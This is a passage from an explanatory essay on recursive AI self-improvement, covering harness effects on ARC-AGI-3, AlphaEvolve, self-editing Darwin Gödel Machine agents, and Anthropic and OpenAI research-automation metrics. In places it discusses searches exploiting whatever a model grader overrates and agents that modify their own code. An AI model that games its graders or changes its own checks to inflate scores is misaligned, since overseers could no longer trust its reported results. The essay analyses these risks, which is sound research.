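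Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages its memory. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill evidently came from what people had built into the harness and didn't transfer to the unfamiliar game.

A harness can also limit a model's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, officially scored 7.8 per cent in the summer of 2026. The score looked odd because OpenAI had said on a livestream that Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. If that is right, a model could do much of the work of developing a new service and still do badly at learning a simple game.

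Part of the explanation was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings provided that they were available to every customer and not developed for the benchmark.

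In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
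|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. With maximum effort in both cases, the adapter adds about 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort on the standard harness.

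The adapter's general-purpose features preserve Astra's own work and supply no solutions to the games, so a third of Astra's ability should not be attributed to the adapter. Similarly, a mathematician would prove fewer theorems if she lost her notebook every evening, but we would not attribute part of her ability to the notebook. Changing the model also affected the score more than changing the harness did. On the standard harness, Astra's best score was 55 points above Sol's.

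Astra's results support Ngo on the main point. A single model learned the games as it played, without anyone training a new service for each one. Run in the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. Drexler can fairly answer that the highest-scoring system was a model plus a memory manager, and that this combination still counts as a service under his definition.

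Another of ARC Prize's tests comes closer to what Drexler described. Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG, which allowed it to run code, and built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These were small services built for a new task, as in Drexler's account, but one general model developed them all while doing the task.

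The games may not have been entirely new to the models, because the format has been public since March and developers could have trained later models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility in July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra might have a similar weakness.

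ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A player also finds out when it has solved a level, because the next one begins. The archivist's shorthand reader would get no such signal after reading a page correctly.

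## What have automated machine learning and algorithm discovery shown?

By the time Drexler published his report, researchers had written programs that searched for better neural networks, training algorithms and settings, and could run for weeks without anyone stepping in. These programs and their successors provide the longest record of the kind of loop he described.

Each program has a search space (the set of designs it can try) and a search method that determines which design it tries next. It also needs an automatic score, since a person can't judge every design when a program tries ten thousand of them. In the early work people supplied all three, so it isn't obvious how much the search contributed to a result.

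### Architectures, training algorithms and settings

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller specified an image classifier one choice at a time, such as which layers to connect. A program then built the classifier, trained it, and measured its accuracy on images it hadn't trained on. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, adjusted the controller to favour choices that had led to accurate classifiers. The best design had an error rate of 3.65 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. That was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best network of a similar kind. It was also 1.05 times as fast.

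The gain was larger on Penn Treebank, a text benchmark. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the component that carries information from one word to the next. The resulting model had a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 lower than the previous best. This means roughly that its predictions were as uncertain as a random choice among 62 equally likely words.

The search for a network design used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). The same search would have taken one processor 46 to 61 years.

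The paper that Drexler cited, by Zoph and colleagues in 2017, reduced the computation needed by searching for small building blocks instead of whole networks. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that searching on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, would have taken a great deal of computation. The researchers searched on CIFAR-10 instead, then repeated the winning blocks many times in a bigger network for ImageNet. People decided how the blocks would fit together, and they assumed that a block that worked well on small images would also work on large ones.

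In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bello and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for optimisers, the formulas that turn gradients into changes to a network's parameters. A controller trained by reinforcement learning built formulas from a list of ingredients, including the gradient and its running average. Each formula was scored on how well a small network performed after a short period of training with it. Drexler lists the result as the discovery of superior gradient-descent algorithms. The people who chose the ingredients had already decided roughly what an optimiser would look like.

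Training also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many copies of a network in parallel with different settings. Periodically, the weaker copies were replaced with the parameters and settings of stronger ones, and the settings were then changed slightly at random. The method could therefore find a schedule, such as a learning rate that starts high and falls, while older methods usually looked for one fixed value. For translation, the copies were scored using BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches the wording of human translations. BLEU takes little computation, but it can give a good translation a lower score for using different words.

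### How much the search contributed

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared more sophisticated search methods with one that picks architectures at random. Random search did roughly as well as a leading published method. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who defined the search spaces, in which a typical design was already quite good.

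Li and Talwalkar also found that nobody could exactly reproduce the methods they reviewed, because the researchers had not released the random seeds that determine how a search proceeds. Most papers reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run, which makes it hard to tell whether a search method did well because it was better or by chance.

Some of the larger savings claimed for automated tuning also depend on which method it is compared with. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* credits newer methods with order-of-magnitude savings over naive grid search, which tries every combination on a fixed list. Anyone who was using grid search would see that saving, but random search would be harder to beat.

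*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an attempt to remove most of the human design from the search for learning algorithms. The search started with empty programs, changed them at random using basic mathematical operations, and kept those that scored best on small learning tasks. It discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. When a task called for protection against memorising the examples, it found something similar to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

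*AutoML-Zero* showed that searching a very open space can work, although nearly all the candidates are useless. Remarkably, random changes could find ideas that had taken researchers many years. But researchers already had those ideas, and the tasks were far smaller than the ones they cared about. People also supplied the operations, the tasks and the score.

### Language models that propose the changes

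A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that at least look sensible, so a search that uses one can explore a huge space of programs without spending almost all its time on broken ones.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this approach in 2023 on mathematical problems, including the cap set problem. The aim is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. People wrote a program that built a set by adding points one at a time. A language model repeatedly rewrote the function that ranked the points, and the score was the size of the finished set. FunSearch found a larger set than mathematicians had known, but only in 4 of 140 runs, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026).

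Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips at once |
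| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of using a stronger model | None | Better results |

The bottom row matters most for recursive improvement. If stronger models make AlphaEvolve better, and AlphaEvolve helps Google train stronger models, there is a loop. A run works as follows:

1. A person marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change, provides a first version that runs, however badly, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
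2. AlphaEvolve selects a program from its database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with any equations or papers the person has supplied.
4. Language models propose edits. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a large number quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one.
5. Software applies the edits and runs the evaluation function, usually with easy tests first so that bad programs drop out early.
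6. The new program goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps a variety of good programs, because a mediocre one may lead to something better later. The loop then returns to step 2.

A wrong suggestion from the language model does little harm here because it uses only one evaluation before the system discards it. Novikov and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Results were significantly worse when the model received the same starting program every time, when the prompt contained no background, or when only a small model made the suggestions.

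Matrix multiplication is a good example of what the loop can do because both the goal and the score are exact. Computers multiply numbers more slowly than they add them, so a method with fewer multiplications can be faster. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It reached the best version of that program through 15 successive edits to a standard one.

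Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and found a better one on about 20 per cent. Most of the discoveries were on problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them for AlphaEvolve.

That preparation can take much longer than the run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months identifying constraints they hadn't realised they needed to state and designing scores that would lead the search towards valid solutions. Experts often notice a missing requirement only when a high-scoring program violates it.

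### How much did AlphaEvolve speed up its own development?

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, including the ones that train Gemini. An early version worked on Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if most of its processors are idle, so a bad assignment wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve looked for a function that ranks the machines able to take a job, and found this one:

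score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the corresponding fraction for memory. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal, and to more than 2 otherwise. The function therefore favours machines on which the job would use equal fractions of the free processor capacity and memory.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5, which gives a score of −3. A machine with 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8, which gives about −9. Borg would rank the first machine higher. The job would leave the second machine with 18 free cores but only 2 gigabytes of free memory.

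The team scored candidate functions by running them in a simulator on records of past workloads. It then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and measured the result again after deployment. The function recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average. Building a simulator of this kind takes substantial engineering. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes one that Google built to recreate the state of real clusters and replay the scheduling decisions.

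AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Gemini, a small, heavily used program that multiplies matrices on Google's AI chips. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5 per cent of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than about 5 per cent in total.

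The other two engineering results are harder to count as gains for AI research. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit design for a forthcoming chip, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design software found them independently. It also sped up a kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models, by 32 per cent, but that kernel was for running a model rather than training one.

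The two measurable gains allow a rough estimate of the feedback. If the 0.7 per cent applied fully to the machines that train AI models, Google could do about 1.7 per cent more training than before (1/(0.99 × 0.993) ≈ 1.017). This assumption is generous because the 0.7 per cent is an average over all of Google's computing. If research speed were proportional to the amount of training, which is also generous, research that used to take a year would take 359 days. Doubling the speed would take about 41 rounds of this size, and later rounds might well bring [smaller gains](#).

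The estimate leaves out engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising a kernel took a few days of automated experiments instead of several months of dedicated work. If many tasks in a laboratory were like this one, the saving in labour could matter far more than the 1 per cent. The estimate also excludes any improvement in AlphaEvolve from running on better Gemini models, which they didn't measure separately. AlphaEvolve closed the loop that Drexler described, but the measured feedback is weak.

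### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improved programs that other people and systems use, but it did not change its own search procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine does modify itself, though on a small scale. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

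The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that can edit its own Python code, which gives a language model instructions and tools. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed. The experiment began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined records of its past attempts, proposed a new feature, and added it to a copy of its own code. The copy then tried programming tasks, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

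The best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the changes were ones a good engineer might have tried. For example, one let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and another had it make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

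Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so it never benefited from the improvements. This version improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This result is better evidence for recursion than the headline scores, because an ordinary search could also have produced rising scores. A version without the archive also did worse, since one bad change made all later changes harder.

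The improvements carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the simple agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent. The improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the one evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

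The gain was this large partly because the researchers deliberately began with a very basic agent. After about two weeks of computing, the result was comparable to the best open-source agent designed by people, but still behind the best commercial ones. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain was on a system that expert engineers had already optimised, so comparing the two figures is a poor way to judge which method is more powerful.

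Self-modification worked here partly because editing the agent's code is a programming task. Zhang and colleagues describe as a key assumption that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. This assumption would be much less plausible for an agent that got better at something like medical advice. The fixed language model also limits how much the agent can improve. The researchers suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains the model, but each attempt would then require a training run.

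### What later systems changed

Later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly look for better ways to choose and make edits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent with a modest score may still have descendants that perform well. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares an agent's work on several tasks, or two agents' work on the same task, before making an edit, whereas earlier systems usually based each edit on a single failure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the edits.

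Scores have risen considerably. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks of 56.7 per cent (34 tasks) for Wang and colleagues and 78.3 per cent (47 tasks) for Liu and colleagues. But the systems used different language models, so much of the difference may come from the models and not from better self-modification.

Algorithm search has become cheaper and more widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, for a total of $28. The system was a single Python script that called a language model once per round and kept no database of past programs. An independent program verified each packing.

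In AlphaEvolve, people designed the search loop and the language model only fills in step 4. Other researchers have let the model run the search. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides which earlier ideas to revisit and what to try next, while a separate verifier still scores the results.

Drexler expected people to keep defining both search spaces and tasks for some time. This has held up less well for search spaces than for tasks. People hardly need to list the designs a system may consider when it can rewrite whole programs, and agents have begun to take over the search method too. People still usually decide what counts as a good result.

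### Which research tasks have an automatic score?

A useful score has to be cheap enough to compute thousands of times. It also has to be reliable, so that a design with a high score is actually better for the purpose people have in mind. The kernel for Gemini met both conditions, because a program can time a calculation in moments and the new tile sizes couldn't change its answer. Many research tasks meet only one of them, or neither:

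| Research task | Possible automatic score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | Running time, with a check that the output is the same | Test inputs may differ from real use |
| Choosing an architecture | Accuracy of a small trial network | The advantage may vanish in a large network |
| Selecting training data | Benchmark results of a small model trained on it | The score favours data that resembles the benchmark |
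| Planning a full-sized training run | Performance of the finished model | One score can take months |
| Testing for rare harmful behaviour | Number of failures found | Nobody knows how many the tests missed |
| Designing a benchmark | None that is obvious | Someone must decide what is worth measuring |
| Choosing a research problem | Influence on later work | The answer may take years |

Large training runs require too much computing for a direct search. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. A three-month run on 5,000 chips uses about 11 million chip-hours, over 100,000 times as much. Researchers have to use small trials instead, as Zoph and colleagues did with CIFAR-10.

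Luck can mislead a search even when its score is sensible and quick to compute. Suppose 80 coding agents are equally good, and each has an even chance of solving any of 60 tasks. They will solve 30 on average, but the luckiest will probably solve about 39. The top score would then be 65 per cent, even though that agent is no better than the other 79. Testing the winner on fresh tasks exposes this, so the unused workloads in the Borg experiment and the second benchmark in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment are stronger evidence than the scores that guided the search. Some newer systems include the same precaution. AIDE², listed in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation.

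A language model can grade candidates when no formula captures what people want. AlphaEvolve offers this as an option, for instance to favour simpler programs. Model grading extends automatic scoring to many more tasks, but a search through thousands of candidates is also very good at finding whatever the grader overrates, such as the long answers in the earlier example of a model training its successor. Agents that carry out whole research projects face this problem at every stage, because nobody has an exact test for whether a hypothesis is interesting or a conclusion is fair.

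AI could also learn to write evaluation functions, which would fit Drexler's view that every part of research is a task like any other. But a search for better evaluation functions would need its own way to tell good ones from bad. The experts who used AlphaEvolve recognized bad ones by noticing that high-scoring results weren't what they had wanted.

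## How much of their own AI research have the leading laboratories automated?

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code, and OpenAI's research agents were running about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. People at both companies still chose the problems and decided which results to act on.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies themselves, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Each company chooses what to count, and figures that sound alike can measure quite different things.

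### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. The figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. If anything, people typed less than the remaining share of the merged code, because Anthropic does not credit Claude with all the lines it wrote and other software generated some of the rest.

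The share of code written by Claude is a poor measure of how much of the thinking Claude did. An engineer might explain a feature, reject two drafts and accept a third, and every line would presumably still count as Claude's. More code also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

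Success rates on whole tasks are more informative. On the most open-ended problems that staff gave it, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction, so a session with a fault that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

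Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent, on code that experts had already tuned. The comparison between models is more useful because they all start from the same code. It shows very rapid improvement at a task that can be scored exactly and with little compute, the kind of task where automated search was already strongest.

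Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a study it published in April. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The study measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

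If the two researchers each worked forty hours, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem, so the result is weak evidence of who works better per hour. It does show that agents can use time and money to search through ideas, not only programs. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a familiar weakness of searches that rely on small trials.

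Anthropic's test of research judgement is harder to interpret. Its staff found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

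These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Improving on bad decisions is useful, but to run a project a model would also have to recognise which decisions were bad without seeing how the session ended, and the test did not measure whether the models could do this.

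### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype intended to measure automation across the company's research as a whole. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Epoch AI had divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

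Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels of AI involvement. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

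If a training run became slow at AL3, an engineer might tell Claude which records to compare and which fixes to try. At AL4, she would ask Claude to find and fix the cause, and then she would check the outcome. At AL5, Claude could fix the problem without anyone having noticed it first.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4) in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Most of the work, at least 64 per cent, was therefore still at AL3, where a person closely directs a model that does much of the work.

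Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The models might overrate the contribution of models. Even if the ratings are unbiased, the records could overstate that contribution, because an agent may record every step of its work while a researcher's crucial idea may go unrecorded. These errors seem unlikely to account for the whole rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. But the boundary between close direction and supervision is a matter of judgement, and a moderate improvement across many tasks could move many of them across that boundary within a few months.

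About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for all AI research, but about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research done by AI. By this measure, agents' share of safety research was about twice their share of Anthropic's AI research overall. When work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher.

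### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that by September 2026 the company's AI would be able to help with research at the level of an intern, and that a more capable system would follow by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target, by its own measurements.

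OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Because the tasks must be well-defined, a researcher may first have to turn a vague worry about a model into a precise question, which could itself take a day. The definition is close to Drexler's idea of a service, since the system takes a bounded task from a client and returns a result. The system planned for 2028 could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision.

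In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. eWeek points out that the ratio does not measure how many researchers agents could replace. If four agents spend an afternoon on the same bug, they add four afternoons to the total, however quickly a person might have fixed it.

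The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of computing power had grown significantly over the same period, which by itself would allow more experiments.

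Agents often needed help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at real tasks that researchers had given them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour range involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a hint that took the researcher a minute, or a change of plan that may have been the hardest part of the task.

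This is consistent with the announcement, since the definition allows for human direction, but it shows that the intern is still far from being a researcher who can work alone for several days. The results also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain, which may well include much of the more exploratory research.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using the same Epoch AI taxonomy, whose six phases are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

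That fraction is a share of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. Planning would account for few tokens even if agents did all of it, because a decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment can take thousands of tokens. Stronger evidence that people keep this role comes from OpenAI, which says that people set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

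People at OpenAI do seem to spend less time helping colleagues with technical problems. Researchers used to take these problems to an internal channel and to office hours held by other teams. Posts in the channel declined in 2026, attendance at office hours fell, and one team stopped holding them so it could spend the time on other improvements.

### What happened when outsiders checked

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research questions and had human experts judge the answers. The questions came from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models presumably had not seen the answers in training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

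Two case studies are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, the case studies make a useful contrast with Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, where the agents had a numerical score to raise and raised it almost to the maximum. In the case studies, the agents had to satisfy people who understood the question, and working code was not enough.

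Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), judged that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. *Research acceleration* reports rising success rates, but the two sets of tasks may not be the same. Agents may be improving at the jobs researchers choose to hand over without improving much at the research those jobs support.

One widely used outside measure is nearing its limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure, and did not regard its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed in June 2026, as robust. Sixteen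 hours is two working days, so OpenAI's claim about tasks that take a few days lies just beyond the range that METR could test reliably.

### Is Anthropic's research moving faster?

None of these measures shows how much AI speeds up research as a whole. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected to relying on such surveys because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

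Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought that well-informed employees would give a figure much closer to 1.5 than to 4. His own low-confidence guess was similar. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a higher figure by applying standard economic models to the eightfold rise in code, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues dispute it.

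Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, according to the system card (a document about tests and risks) that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR published the most thorough check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and had interviewed the company's researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the true factor could be between 1.3 and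 3.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Factor | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | Output per person with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
| Redwood Research | About 1.55 | How much faster staff would have to work without AI to get as much done |
| Kwa | Over 2 | A researcher's effective output, counting only the gain from coding agents |
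| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Acceleration in model improvement, before METR added newer unreleased models |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 | Self-reported productivity with the best internal model |
| METR, November 2026 | About 2 | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks |

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and making one person faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

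METR relied more on Anthropic's benchmark scores, which the company combines into an index modelled on one from Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

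This conflicts less with the September system card than it appears to. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR's central estimate is therefore slightly short of a doubling due to AI, though its range extends well above a doubling, and METR's data ran a month later than the card. The two assessments do give different impressions of where things are heading. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August public risk report and found that it understated the acceleration already under way.

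METR's figure is also uncertain. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and automated research is best at improving performance on such tasks. Research that optimises for benchmark scores could therefore speed up the index more than it speeds up useful progress, which is Reed's worry about an automated laboratory. METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look fast. However, the estimate could soon be too low if agents take over more of the research.

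Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

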